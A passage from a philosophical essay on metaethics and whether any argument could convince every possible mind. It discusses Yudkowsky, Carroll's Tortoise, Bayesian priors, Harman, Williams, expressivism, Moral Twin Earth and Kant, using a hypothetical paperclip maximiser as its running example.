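The move from the second step to the third is easier to question, because the altered system has to be a mind that really rejects the argument. If someone grabs a woman's arm and raises it during a vote, she hasn't voted. Similarly, the grey man might change only the signal for acceptance, while the mind goes on believing the conclusion. Yudkowsky could answer that the engineer should change everything that makes up the belief, including its effects on what the mind later says and does. It would then be hard to see in what sense the mind still believed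 the conclusion. But if the argument relies on very basic reasoning, changing that much might leave something that can't think at all, and its failure to accept the argument would be no more of a problem for the argument than a rock's failure to accept it.

### Rules before premises

Yudkowsky discusses the rock in *Created Already In Motion* (2008), where he argues that a mind needs working rules of inference before any premise can move it. He takes the idea from a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll, the mathematician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Achilles offers the Tortoise an argument from Euclid:

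- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So the two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles gets him to accept another premise, C, which states that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but still not Z. Achilles therefore needs a premise D, which states that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on forever. More premises can't help, because the Tortoise doesn't infer anything from the ones he has. A mind that reasons adds Z to its beliefs when it believes A, B and "if A and B, then Z". Adding Z is a process in the mind, and believing a description of that process doesn't make the mind carry it out.

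Yudkowsky argues that the same is true of action, and invents the word "fuzzle" to show it. Suppose a mind believes it is fuzzle to pull a toddler off a railway track, and sees a toddler on the track. It will do nothing unless it also has a mechanism that turns "this is fuzzle" into movement. Teaching it that doing fuzzle things is fuzzle would not supply that mechanism, because it would only add another belief.

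One reader objected that the Tortoise could demand a second mechanism to make the mind apply the first, then a third to make it apply the second. Yudkowsky replied that mechanisms act rather than make statements. Somebody has to apply a written rule, but a dropped stone falls without anyone applying the law of gravity.

Another reader pointed out that "fuzzle", as Yudkowsky describes it, could label anything a mind chooses to do, moral or not. This is true, but the example still shows how a mind could accept a moral claim without being motivated by it, as some psychopaths may.

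A third reader complained that although every mind has to start somewhere, this doesn't show that it starts in the right place. Yudkowsky's example of two Bayesians raises the same problem. A Bayesian begins with some probabilities, called a *prior*, and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Suppose that two Bayesians watch somebody draw four red balls and one white ball from a large barrel. The first began by treating every proportion of red balls as equally likely. By a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession, it should give the next ball this probability of being red:

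(red balls seen + 1) ÷ (balls seen + 2) = (4 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2) = 5/7.

The second revises its beliefs by the same rule but arrives at 2/7 because it had a different prior. Yudkowsky doesn't say what that prior was, and at least two kinds would give 2/7.

The second Bayesian might have begun by expecting mostly white balls, as if it had already seen one red ball and thirteen white ones. It then gives red a probability of (5 + 1) ÷ (19 + 2) = 6/21 = 2/7. The disagreement shrinks as both see more balls. After 400 red balls and 100 white ones, the first Bayesian gives red a probability of about 80%, and the second about 78%.

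The second Bayesian might instead think that whichever colour has come up less often is more likely to come next. Its formula replaces the number of red balls in the first formula with the number of white balls, so it gives red a probability of (1 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2) = 2/7. After the same 500 balls it gives red a probability of about 20%, and it will never learn from its mistakes. Yudkowsky jokes that such a mind would cite its method's past failures as a reason to trust it.

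Some philosophers conclude from such cases that Bayesian reasoning is arbitrary, since no evidence could force every possible reasoner to agree. Yudkowsky thinks they are imagining an ideal judge who has no assumptions but could still be convinced by a good argument. But a mind without assumptions couldn't learn from what it saw, so it would be something like the rock.

The maximiser's disagreement with humans is unlikely to fade as the first kind does, because it needn't be about the facts.

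### Counting exceptions

Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds, counting only those that could be specified in a trillion bits or less. A trillion bits allow 2 to the power of a trillion combinations, a number with about 300 billion digits. He writes that any claim about all these minds therefore has that many chances to be false, while any claim that at least one of them does something has that many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an article on a website about AI alignment, makes the same point with a billion yes-or-no design choices.

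These figures count descriptions, most of which don't describe a mind. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers all the programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory, which is eight trillion bits. Nearly all of them would crash or get stuck in a loop, and only a minuscule fraction of the rest would be intelligent systems that could design their own successors. But there are so many programs that Harris still expects a large number of such systems to be possible.

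A more serious problem is the word "chances", which suggests a lottery. Suppose that each of ten billion minds had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of rejecting some argument. The probability that none of them rejected it would be

(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^10,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00005.

But whether a design has some property usually depends on logic rather than chance. The angles of every triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees, even though there are infinitely many such triangles. Some claims about all minds are like this. Yampolskiy argues that a human mind can't fully understand a mind with many more possible states than it has, because it has too few states to represent them all. The same argument applies to any finite mind, however many such minds there are.

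The number of possible minds therefore doesn't show that for every argument, some possible mind rejects it, since something about minds might make some arguments impossible to reject. Yudkowsky allows for this by claiming only that for almost any "logically consistent property" we might imagine, some possible mind has it. His transistor example is better evidence because it gives a method for turning a mind that accepts an argument into one that doesn't.

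Suppose, for example, that a mind's design consists of ten bits, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible designs. Suppose also that a mind accepts a certain argument only if its first three bits are all 1. The other seven bits can be anything, so 2⁷ = 128 designs accept the argument and 896 reject it. It is easy to turn a design that accepts the argument into an exception, because changing any one of its first three bits is enough.

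How often we should expect to meet a mind that rejects the argument depends on how minds are made, even though the same 896 rejecting designs are possible in every case. If a factory sets every bit by tossing a coin, 87.5% of its minds will reject the argument. If it sets each of the first three bits to 1 with 99% probability, about 97% of its minds will accept it, since 0.99³ ≈ 0.97. If it only makes perfect copies of one accepting design, all of its minds will accept it.

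With infinitely many minds, it is unclear what it means to say that "most" of them are alike in some way. Yampolskiy expects the study of minds to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds", but the share of an infinite set that has some property can depend on the order in which we count. If we count 1, 2, 3, 4, half of all whole numbers seem to be even. If we list two odd numbers for each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, every number still appears exactly once, but only a third seem to be even. To say that most minds are inhuman, we have to decide how much weight to give each kind. Yampolskiy recognises part of this problem, since he asks how evolution and designers' choices affect where minds are concentrated.

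Harris's model gives one way of assigning the weights. Each AI program has a certain probability of designing each possible successor, and humans decide how much computing power each successor gets. Harris calls a program "reachable" if some chain of designers, starting with the first program, could produce it. An unreachable program will never run in his model, even though it is just as possible as the others.

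People who agree that the space of possible minds is vast can still disagree about which parts of it AI developers will reach. Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that AI systems, like humans, will probably occupy only a small corner of it, just as real-world data usually fill only a small part of the space of possible combinations. Karpathy (2025), in *The space of minds*, stresses the process that produces a mind. Natural selection shaped animals to survive in a dangerous and often social world, while AI companies train language models to imitate human text, then to complete tasks and please users. He thinks these models are our first contact with non-animal intelligence, though they are still rooted in human writing.

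Pope could be right about every AI that anyone ever builds, and Yudkowsky could still be right that, for any given argument, some possible mind rejects it. The patients in the hospital should care more about Pope's claim. But even if he is right, they would be safe only if every mind in the small corner would leave their beds alone.

### Mathematics has the same problem

The engineer could use the grey man to stop a mind from accepting any claim or rule, whether that 2 + 2 = 4, that the earth is billions of years old, or even the rule of inference that the Tortoise lacked. If there are no universally compelling arguments in ethics, there are none in mathematics or science either. Hardly anyone concludes from this that the earth has no particular age, so it would be odd to conclude on this basis alone that cruelty is not really wrong.

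Yudkowsky's essay doesn't refute moral realism, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. He meant the argument to be general, and wrote that whatever objectivity consists in, it can't depend on an argument that would convince every physically possible mind. He also thinks that some things really are right, on an account of "right" that doesn't require every mind to care about them. His argument would refute moral realism only if moral truths, unlike truths about the age of the earth, had to be able to convince everyone. Hume demanded something similar when he asked rationalists to prove that their laws would influence every well-disposed mind. But a realist can say that a moral law applies to the maximiser whether or not any argument could convince it.

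The comparison with mathematics removes an objection to moral realism, but realists still need a reason to think there are moral truths. No argument for astrology would convince every possible mind either, and this doesn't make astrology as credible as arithmetic.

Yudkowsky's argument that some possible mind would reject any given argument does not defeat itself. He can consistently hold that his own argument is sound and that a mind with a grey man in the right place would reject it.

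### Minds that work

People who say that a proof would convince anyone usually mean any mind that works properly, not rocks or sabotaged transistors. Among such minds, arithmetic looks much closer to universal. A paperclip maximiser that thought two coils of wire and two more made three would plan badly and make fewer paperclips. Arithmetic is useful for almost any goal, so we would expect most successful minds to rely on it.

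Morality doesn't obviously have this advantage. A maximiser that rejected every moral argument might make just as many paperclips, or more. Rejecting morality is a disadvantage for a mind that already cares about other people, or that needs the cooperation of those who do. A powerful enough maximiser might do neither. The transistor example doesn't show this difference, because the grey man can block a moral conclusion as easily as an arithmetical one.

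Restricting the claim to minds that work is reasonable, as long as we don't define "working" by which arguments a mind accepts. Yudkowsky complains about people who say that anything that doesn't think their way is "by definition" not a mind. If a working mind has to accept good moral arguments, then every working mind accepts them by definition, but the maximiser will still take the beds whether or not we call it a mind.

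A better test would not mention any particular arguments. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. The maximiser could be highly intelligent by this definition. It wants only paperclips for their own sake, but it would be good at achieving any other goal that led to more of them.

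Even minds that pass this test needn't accept every sound argument. The same paper argues that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with surprising errors that few humans would make. A brilliant engineer could build bridges for centuries without trouble if its only defect were that it couldn't accept the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A mind might even benefit from rejecting a sound argument that the earth is old, if its employer fired anyone who believed it. So there may be no single proof that all working minds would accept. They are likely to share simpler habits, such as counting correctly, drawing simple inferences and expecting the future to resemble the past.

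Defenders of a universal morality could argue that something like morality is among these basic habits. They might say that minds which live together and compete for limited resources all need rules of fair dealing, or that enough intelligence eventually leads to good values. The second claim conflicts with the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The transistor example doesn't settle this dispute, because it shows only that an exception is possible, and these claims are about what usually happens to minds that work.

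### Being persuaded and being committed

An argument might be compelling in the sense that everyone who hears it will accept it, or in the sense that everyone is *committed* to its conclusion, whether or not they realise it. If a tired accountant adds 17 and 25 and gets 32, the rules of addition she uses every day still commit her to 42, even if nobody can persuade her of it at the time.

The grey man threatens only the first kind of universality. He stops a mind from accepting a conclusion without changing what follows from its other beliefs. Kant, for example, thought that the command not to lie applies to every rational being, without thinking that his arguments would persuade every liar. Few philosophers have believed in a moral argument that would persuade everyone, so Yudkowsky's conclusion threatens them much less than it may seem to.

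However, philosophers who talk about commitment have to say what determines a mind's commitments. If a mind is committed to whatever it would conclude by reasoning correctly under its own rules, then minds with different rules could have different commitments. The Bayesian who always expects the rarer colour next makes no mistake by its own rules, so it would be committed to its terrible predictions.

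Suppose instead that a mind is committed to what it would conclude by the *right* rules, whatever rules it has. We can then say that this Bayesian reasons badly, even though we could never convince it. We can also say that the maximiser is committed to leaving the beds alone, but only if we can show that the right rules lead to that conclusion. For arithmetic, we can point out that the maximiser already has to count paperclips to pursue its goal. Some followers of Kant hope to argue similarly for morality, by showing that anything that acts for reasons is already committed to moral requirements. Yudkowsky's argument neither supports nor refutes them.

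His argument does more damage to two hopes about artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky describes people who think that nobody needs to program moral principles into an AI, because any sufficiently advanced mind would discover them. Others hope that an AI free from human interference would arrive at virtues we haven't thought of, as he says he did in 1996. Both hopes might come true for a particular AI, if its design or training made it respond to moral reasons. But it would have to respond to them before anyone began to argue with it, because a sound argument would not be enough to make it do so.

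## What "ought" means when said of a mind that does not care

Suppose a paperclip maximiser is about to destroy a village for its metal. It has heard every argument against doing so and can explain each one better than the villagers can, but it carries on. A villager says, "It ought not to do this." Saying this won't stop the machine, and philosophers disagree about whether her claim is true and what it would mean for it to be true.

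### A requirement the machine can ignore

A moral realist can read the villager's claim literally. On this view, destroying the village is wrong whatever anyone feels about it, so the requirement to leave it alone applies to the maximiser. The maximiser might even accept this as calmly as it would any other fact. Many realists wouldn't be surprised, since accepting a requirement is different from being moved by it.

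But the rules of duelling also applied to officers who had no good reason to fight. Philippa Foot's "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972) makes a similar point about etiquette, whose rules apply even to people who think them silly and may have no reason to follow them. If morality applies to the maximiser only in this way, the villager's sentence is true but may give the maximiser no reason to comply.

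Realists usually reply that moral requirements, unlike etiquette, give everyone a reason to comply. On this view the villagers' deaths count against the maximiser's plan, whether or not it cares about them. J. L. Mackie objected in *Ethics* (1977) that reasons that hold whatever the agent wants would be unlike anything else in the universe. Realists can answer with Cuneo's comparison between moral reasons and reasons to believe what the evidence supports. But the maximiser needs evidence to make paperclips, whereas it can ignore the villagers' deaths without losing anything it wants. Realists have to hold that it still has a reason to spare them.

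### Harman's beings from outer space

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that the villager would be misusing the word "ought". In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), he imagined intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and have no concern for human life or happiness. The fact that an act would injure people gives them no reason to avoid it. We would resist them, call them terrible enemies and perhaps destroy them, but Harman thought it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack us, or that it would be wrong of them to do so.

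Harman called judgements of this kind *inner judgements*. They include judgements that someone ought or ought not to do something, or that it is right or wrong *of* them to do it, but not judgements that someone is evil or that an institution is unjust. Harman argued that when we make an inner judgement, we imply that the agent has reasons to act and that we endorse those reasons, so the judgement sounds odd if we think such reasons could not move the agent. To his ear, "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak. He thought the size of the crime doesn't explain this, because the same remark about Stalin sounds less odd if we imagine a Stalin who dreaded the deaths he was causing but believed the alternative was worse.

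On Harman's account, the villagers can still say "ought" of the maximiser in several senses. They can say that it ought to reach the church by noon, meaning that they expect it to. They can say that it ought to start with the railway bridge, meaning that this would be the efficient way to collect steel. They can also say that machines ought not to be destroying villages, meaning that it is terrible that this happens. They can even say that what the maximiser does is wrong, as long as they don't say that it is wrong *of the maximiser*.

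He compared "ought" to "big". A dog can be big for a chihuahua and small for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is big without a comparison in mind. Similarly, he thought that a moral "ought" relates four things:

Ought(A, D, C, M).

To say that agent A ought to do D means roughly that, given A's motives M and considerations C, D is the act A has the best reasons to do. When a villager tells a neighbour that he ought to return a borrowed ladder, M includes their shared wish to keep promises. A paperclip maximiser has no such wish, so the judgement fails if M includes it. If M is instead the machine's desire for paperclips, the formula implies that it ought to destroy the village.

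Harman suggested that the motives in M are intentions to keep an unspoken agreement, which people hold on the understanding that others will keep it too. He thought this explained why people consider it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. Rich and poor would both gain from a rule against harm, but the rich would give more help than they got, so they would agree only to a weaker rule about helping. Loren Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, repeats an objection from the philosopher Christopher New. A strong but poor man has little to gain from promising not to harm a weak but rich one, because he could take the rich man's money. The maximiser is in the strong man's position, since it wants the village's metal and has nothing to fear from the villagers.

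Lomasky's main argument is that telling the machine "You ought not to" would be pointless but not a misuse of language. He agrees that an "ought" is senseless when addressed to a car that has hit a pedestrian, since a car can't respond to any reason. The gangster in Harman's own example is different. He works for Murder, Incorporated, has to kill a bank manager, and would only laugh at moral objections, but he would understand and agree if you told him that he ought to get on with the killing. Lomasky argues that if this sentence makes sense, so does its denial.

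Harman could answer that the gangster takes this "ought" to be relative to his loyalty to the gang, and that in this sense the denial is meaningful but false. Lomasky has a better argument, based on conversations the gangster never hears. Suppose a friend of yours hates murder but thinks the gangster has accepted a contract and that people should keep their agreements. Telling her "He ought not to kill him" could change her mind. The villagers might have a similar disagreement if one of them thought the maximiser had bought the land fairly and could do as it liked there. The others could insist that it still ought not to destroy the village, and they would be arguing about what the machine may do, not about how sad the result would be.

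Harman could still say that they are only evaluating the act, whereas "it ought not to" also implies that the machine has a reason to stop. Some people won't hear that implication, and to them "Hitler ought not to have done it" may sound like an understatement rather than a mistake. How "ought" sounds also can't show whether the maximiser has such a reason. Harman assumes it doesn't, because he takes reasons to come from an agent's goals, desires or intentions. He openly sets aside Kant's view that rationality alone could supply reasons.

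### Williams and the reasons an agent has

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued for something close to Harman's assumption in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). He thought a person has a reason to do something only if she could arrive at a motive for doing it by deliberating soundly from the motives she already has. He called this an *internal* reason. An *external* reason would be one she had regardless of her motives.

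A person's internal reasons can differ from his present desires. A man who wants a gin and tonic, and believes the petrol in front of him is gin, has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, even though he wants to. Deliberation can also do more than find means to ends. Someone who vividly imagines being homeless may find he cares about homeless people more than he realised.

Williams took his main example from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, whose family want him to become a soldier because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of reflection would change that. His family might still insist that he has a reason to join the army. Williams replied that a reason for Owen must be one he could act on, and if he did act on it, it would help explain what he did. The family's reason could explain Owen's behaviour only if he came to be moved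 by it. If sound deliberation from his existing motives could bring that about, the reason would be internal. If it couldn't, Williams thought it was unclear what the family were claiming.

By this argument, the maximiser has no reason to spare the village unless sparing it would lead to more paperclips. On Williams's view, the villagers can still criticise it. They can call a person who behaves this way cruel or selfish, and they might find equally harsh words for a machine. But people who insist that such an agent has an external reason seem to want to call it irrational. Williams thought this was the wrong criticism, and it doesn't fit the maximiser, which hasn't miscalculated or overlooked anything.

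Derek Parfit thought that some desires are irrational however consistently a person holds them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he described a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day and that he will hate it when it comes. He seems to have a reason to choose the ache, even if nothing he now wants gives him one. If so, perhaps the maximiser also has reasons that don't depend on what it wants.

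Sharon Street answered in 2009 that Parfit's man looks irrational mainly because we imagine an ordinary person with one odd gap in his concerns. We expect him to panic on Monday night and regret his choice. If his whole outlook fitted his indifference, he would start to look less like a man making a mistake than like an alien. It is easier to see the maximiser this way, because Parfit's man will suffer on Tuesday and wish he had chosen differently, while the maximiser will never object to what it did. Parfit's example could therefore show that people have reasons to avoid their own future agony without showing that the maximiser has any reason to prevent someone else's.

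Christine Korsgaard made a different objection in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986). Williams requires that a reason be able to move an agent who deliberates soundly, but this doesn't settle where sound deliberation leads. If it leads every agent to accept moral requirements, as Kant believed, then even the maximiser has an internal reason to leave the village alone.

### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

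Yudkowsky thinks the villager's sentence can be true even if the maximiser has no reason to care. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he notes that whether someone is "sexy" can depend on both the admirer and the person admired. But if we fix one particular taste, it depends only on the person admired. He thinks "right" works in the second way. It names a fixed standard for judging a situation by whether anyone died, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, whether justice was done, and many other things. Nobody could write out the whole standard, which also covers how moral arguments would change our minds.

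A fixed standard deals with the drug in the water supply much as rigidifying does. In Yudkowsky's version, a pill makes you want to kill people, but killing is still wrong because, by that standard, wrongness depends on whether anyone dies, not on what you want. His *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) compares two calculators. When you press 2 + 3, the first computes 2 + 3. The second computes what it will display, so any answer it gives is correct. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first calculator, since they don't believe that deciding something makes it right.

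This allows moral facts without any special moral substance. If you divide 17 stones into groups of five, two are left over. That remainder is a fact about the pile, though you couldn't find it by examining any one stone, and it would still be a fact if everybody lost interest in division. Similarly, Yudkowsky can say that the destruction of the village fails the standard, and would still fail it after the last villager had died. The maximiser can work this out as well as anyone, but it chooses its actions by how many paperclips they will produce, which it calculates correctly.

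Critics say this only gives human preferences a grander name. One reader of *Morality as Fixed Computation* argued that no standard of this kind is more correct than another except when judged by itself, which is what relativists believe. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed. Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, objected to a later essay in which Yudkowsky described morality as logic "all the way down". He thinks Yudkowsky assumed that life and consciousness are better than paperclips, and that this assumption comes from human biology, not logic.

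A commenter replied on Yudkowsky's behalf that biology explains why people care about this standard and not about one that favours paperclips. That doesn't explain what the standard is. People may have learned to count to keep track of their goats, but arithmetic isn't about goats. Similarly, human evolution may explain why people ask whether anyone died, but it doesn't determine the answer.

This is a good reply to the claim that Yudkowsky has defined "right" as "what humans prefer", since the pill would change what people prefer without changing what is right. The reply doesn't give the standard any authority over the maximiser. The villager can truthfully say that her standard is better, because "better" means scoring higher by her standard. If the maximiser uses "clippier" to mean "leading to more paperclips", it can say just as truthfully that its own plan is clippier. Yudkowsky accepts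 this. He tells readers who hoped for a morality that extends to every mind that he can't give it back to them, and asks why they would want one. A realist will think Yudkowsky has given up what mattered, because on his account the machine violates the villagers' standard but makes no mistake.

Yudkowsky also has to say whose standard the word "right" refers to. *What Is Moral Relativism?* (Harman, 1978) discusses an objection from the American philosopher Charles Stevenson. Suppose Anna says "abortion is wrong" and means that she would feel obliged to avoid abortion if she were impartial and fully informed. Ben says "abortion is not wrong" and means that he would not feel obliged to avoid it under the same conditions. Both could be telling the truth, so they wouldn't be disagreeing, though they obviously think they are. Yudkowsky's account would have the same problem if each person's "right"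 referred to a different standard. He expects most people's standards to be similar enough to avoid this, because humans share so much psychology.

Ord tested this with an imaginary woman, Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. He asked whether her "ought" now refers to her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that it covers both her present concern and her openness to those arguments, so it probably extends to everyone's pleasure. But he admitted that people who heard the same arguments in a different order might end up with different values. If so, Mary's "ought" might not refer to any single set of values.

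### Saying "ought" to express an attitude

Stevenson thought that Anna and Ben do disagree, but in attitude rather than belief, as two people disagree when one wants to go out for dinner and the other wants to stay at home. This is an early form of *expressivism*, the view that moral sentences express attitudes such as approval and disapproval rather than describe facts. For an expressivist, the villager who says "It ought not to do this" is expressing her disapproval of what the maximiser is doing. Her words make sense even if the maximiser doesn't share her attitude and has no reason to. As Harman points out, someone with this view can apply her principles to everyone, including people who reject them.

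Simon Blackburn's version of expressivism covers the case of Yudkowsky's pill. If the villager says that destroying villages would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, she is expressing disapproval of an imagined situation in which people destroy villages and everyone approves. She isn't describing her own feelings, so her claim doesn't depend on her continuing to have them. An expressivist can therefore say almost everything that a realist says about the maximiser.

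The best-known objection comes from Peter Geach, who took the idea from Gottlob Frege. Consider this argument:

1. If the maximiser ought not to destroy the village, its builders ought to switch it off.
2. The maximiser ought not to destroy the village.
3. So its builders ought to switch it off.

The argument is plainly valid. But somebody who asserts only the first line isn't condemning the maximiser, since she might think it is doing nothing wrong. If "ought not" gets its meaning only from expressing disapproval, it seems to mean different things in the first and second lines. The argument would then be invalid, like one that uses "bank" to mean a riverside in one line and a financial institution in the next.

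Allan Gibbard replies in *Thinking How to Live* (2003) that moral judgements are like plans. Someone who accepts the first line has ruled out planning to reject the village's destruction while leaving the builders free not to act. If she also accepts the second line, she must accept the third to be consistent. Critics question whether Gibbard explains *why* it is inconsistent to plan both to do something and not to do it, or just assumes that it is. Even if his reply works, it doesn't show that the maximiser is making a mistake. The villager has ruled out destroying villages and the maximiser hasn't. An expressivist can side with the villager, but she has no neutral fact that would show which of them is right.

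### Moral Twin Earth

We could try to settle what "ought" means by asking whether two communities with different moralities would contradict each other. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the rivers is a chemical he called XYZ instead of H₂O. People there call it "water". If one of them says "Water is not H₂O", she doesn't contradict us, because she is using the word for a different liquid.

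Richard Boyd, a realist, proposed in 1988 that moral words get their meaning in a similar way. On his theory, which Sinan Dogramaci quotes in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (2021), a word refers, roughly, to whatever tends over time to make people's beliefs about it approximately true. If human beliefs about what is "good" respond, in the long run, to what makes people's lives go well, then "good" refers to that.

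Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested this in the early 1990s with an imaginary planet they called Moral Twin Earth. People there argue about what is "right", feel guilty when they do "wrong", and usually do what they call "right". But they feel guilt more strongly than we do and sympathy less strongly, and their moral beliefs respond to strict rules rather than to the results of actions. Suppose an Earth doctor says it is right to break a promise to save five people, and a Twin doctor says it isn't. By Boyd's theory, they are using two words that happen to sound the same, and could both be correct. Horgan and Timmons thought it obvious that the doctors disagree, and concluded that moral words don't work like "water".

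Yudkowsky's account has the same result, because the Twins' "right" would refer to the Twins' standard. He could accept that the two doctors ask different questions and still explain why they seem to disagree. Dogramaci distinguishes disagreement in content, in which two beliefs can't both be true, from disagreement over what to do and disagreement over how to use words. Doctors who have to treat the same patients have a great deal to argue about, even if each is right in her own sense of the word.

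Unlike the Twins, the maximiser has no guilt, blame or apologies, so we might doubt that any of its words mean "right". But it does have to decide what to do, and Matti Eklund argues in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) that this alone creates a problem for realists. Suppose that the maximiser uses "ought*" to make its decisions, as we use "ought" to make ours, but that "ought*" is true of whatever produces the most paperclips. Eklund would call the concept that "ought*" expresses an *alternative normative concept*. If the villager says that the maximiser ought not to destroy the village, and the maximiser says that it ought* to, both statements are true.

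The villager might reply that "ought" is the word that everyone ought to use. This is true, but the maximiser can say, equally truly, that everyone ought* to use "ought*", since that would lead to more paperclips. Each word is the right one to use by its own standard, and there seems to be no neutral word in which to ask which is really worth following. A realist could establish every truth about what the maximiser ought to do without establishing that "ought" is a better guide than "ought*".

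Eklund suggests that realists could escape if a word's role in deciding what to do determines what it refers to. Any word with that role would then refer to the same thing, whoever used it. The maximiser's "ought*" would mean "ought", so it and the villager would really disagree, as the realist wants. The maximiser's claim that it ought* to destroy the village would be false (or, less comfortably, the villager's claim would be). But it is hard to see how the role alone could fix the reference when the maximiser has only ever used the word in favour of paperclips.

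### Whether Street's creatures contradict us

The same difficulty affects Street's Darwinian dilemma, in which creatures that had evolved differently would value different things. Dogramaci points out that this difference threatens our moral beliefs only if those creatures' beliefs contradict ours. If a thousand groups hold incompatible views and none has special reason to trust its own, each has at best one chance in a thousand of being right. But if the groups use different concepts, they could all be right, just as someone in London who says that January is in winter and someone in Sydney who says that it is in summer are both right.

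Street describes possible creatures who judge that killing infants is praiseworthy. Dogramaci asks how she knows that their judgments are about praiseworthiness. Answering him requires a theory of what gives their thoughts their content. According to one such theory, we should interpret a creature, within certain limits, so that as many of its beliefs as possible are true. On this view, if these creatures regularly apply a word to killing infants, it probably doesn't mean "praiseworthy". The history that gave them their moral beliefs would also have given them concepts that make most of those beliefs true. The same would be true of us, so it wouldn't be luck that most of our moral beliefs were true.

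Dogramaci uses this to defend realism. He thinks hurting a pig for fun is wrong for everyone. But his defence makes Eklund's problem harder to avoid. If creatures who praise the killing of infants are mostly right in their own terms, a realist has to explain why our terms matter more than theirs. If they share our concepts, the realist has to explain why we were lucky enough to evolve true beliefs when they didn't. Street could press either point, though the first would cast doubt on the importance of our moral beliefs, not their truth.

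Some disputes about morality may only be about words. *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011), an essay on the website LessWrong, compares them to arguing about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there. Once we say that the tree makes vibrations in the air but causes no experience of hearing, there is nothing left to argue about. We could treat the maximiser in the same way. Its plan reduces well-being and increases the number of paperclips, and everyone can agree on both points without using "ought". But even then, the villagers and the machine would still have incompatible goals for the village.

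### What people say about aliens

Dogramaci has no firm intuition about whether such distant communities disagree, and he doubts that surveys of other people's intuitions would help. Psychologists have run several. In 2004 Shaun Nichols told people that John thought it was okay to hit others just because you feel like it, and that Fred thought it wasn't. About 78% said one was right and the other wrong. The rest said there was no fact of the matter.

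Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), suspected that people answered this way because they pictured two people much like themselves. They gave 223 students in New York two stories. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In the other, Dylan stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. The researchers then told each student that a classmate thought the act wrong and somebody else thought it permissible. For some students, the person who thought it permissible was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, it was a member of the Mamilons, an imaginary warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or friendship whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

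The students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar, which is very like a paperclip maximiser. Answers varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of more than 2 points, so the low average for the Pentar doesn't mean that nearly everyone thought both could be right. In a second study, 151 students in Singapore showed the same pattern more weakly. The identity of the other judge explained about 16% of the variation in answers in New York but only 4% in Singapore.

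In *Folk Moral Objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) suggested that the students might have assumed the Pentar misunderstood what had happened. Someone told that a Pentar approves of the stabbing might suppose it believes the victim consented or was guilty of some crime. The Pentar and the classmate would then be judging different acts, and both could be right without any relativism. Sousa and colleagues repeated the original experiment and asked participants about such assumptions, and the answers supported this suspicion. In further experiments they described the act more fully and varied whether the alien could understand it, and most people then said that only one side could be right. This is better evidence about the maximiser than the original study, because the maximiser understands exactly what it is doing to the village.

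The studies also assume that if two people disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. *Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* illustrates this with numbers. If one person says that 2,377 is prime and another says that it isn't, they can't both be right. But if one says "I am an epistemologist" and the other says "I am not", both can be right, and they aren't disagreeing. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe reported in 2018 that in some cases people said two speakers disagreed about a moral claim but denied that either had to be incorrect. If ordinary speakers think like this, the feeling that we disagree with the people of Moral Twin Earth doesn't show that one side is mistaken.

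In the New York and Singapore studies, the Pentar only gives an opinion about what a human has done. A student could think the Pentar's opinion is correct by Pentar standards and still think a Pentar holding a knife ought to put it down.

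## Arguments that morality binds every rational agent

A Pentar has no pity, so appealing to pity won't make it put down the knife. An argument addressed to it has to start from something it does have. Like the paperclip maximiser, it has a goal, chooses means and can presumably think about its choices. Kant and several later philosophers argue that any being that can do these things is already committed to morality. Others start from pleasure and pain, and argue that these matter in the same way no matter who is considering them.

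### Kant's self-governing will

Kant gives his main argument in the last section of the *Groundwork*. In outline:

1. Anyone who chooses for reasons has to think of her choices as free, and not as effects of something outside her reasoning.
2. A free will must still follow some law, because movements that followed no law would be random and would not be choices.
3. If a desire supplied the law, the will would not be free, so the will must supply the law itself.
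4. The only law it can supply without relying on a desire is the moral law, which is to act only on principles that you could will everyone to follow. (Critics reject this step.)
5. So the moral law binds everyone who chooses for reasons.

Kant's best-known example is a man who wants to borrow money and plans to promise falsely that he will pay it back. If everyone who was short of money did this, no lender would believe such promises, and the man's plan would fail. So he can't will both that everyone act on his principle and that he succeed by acting on it.

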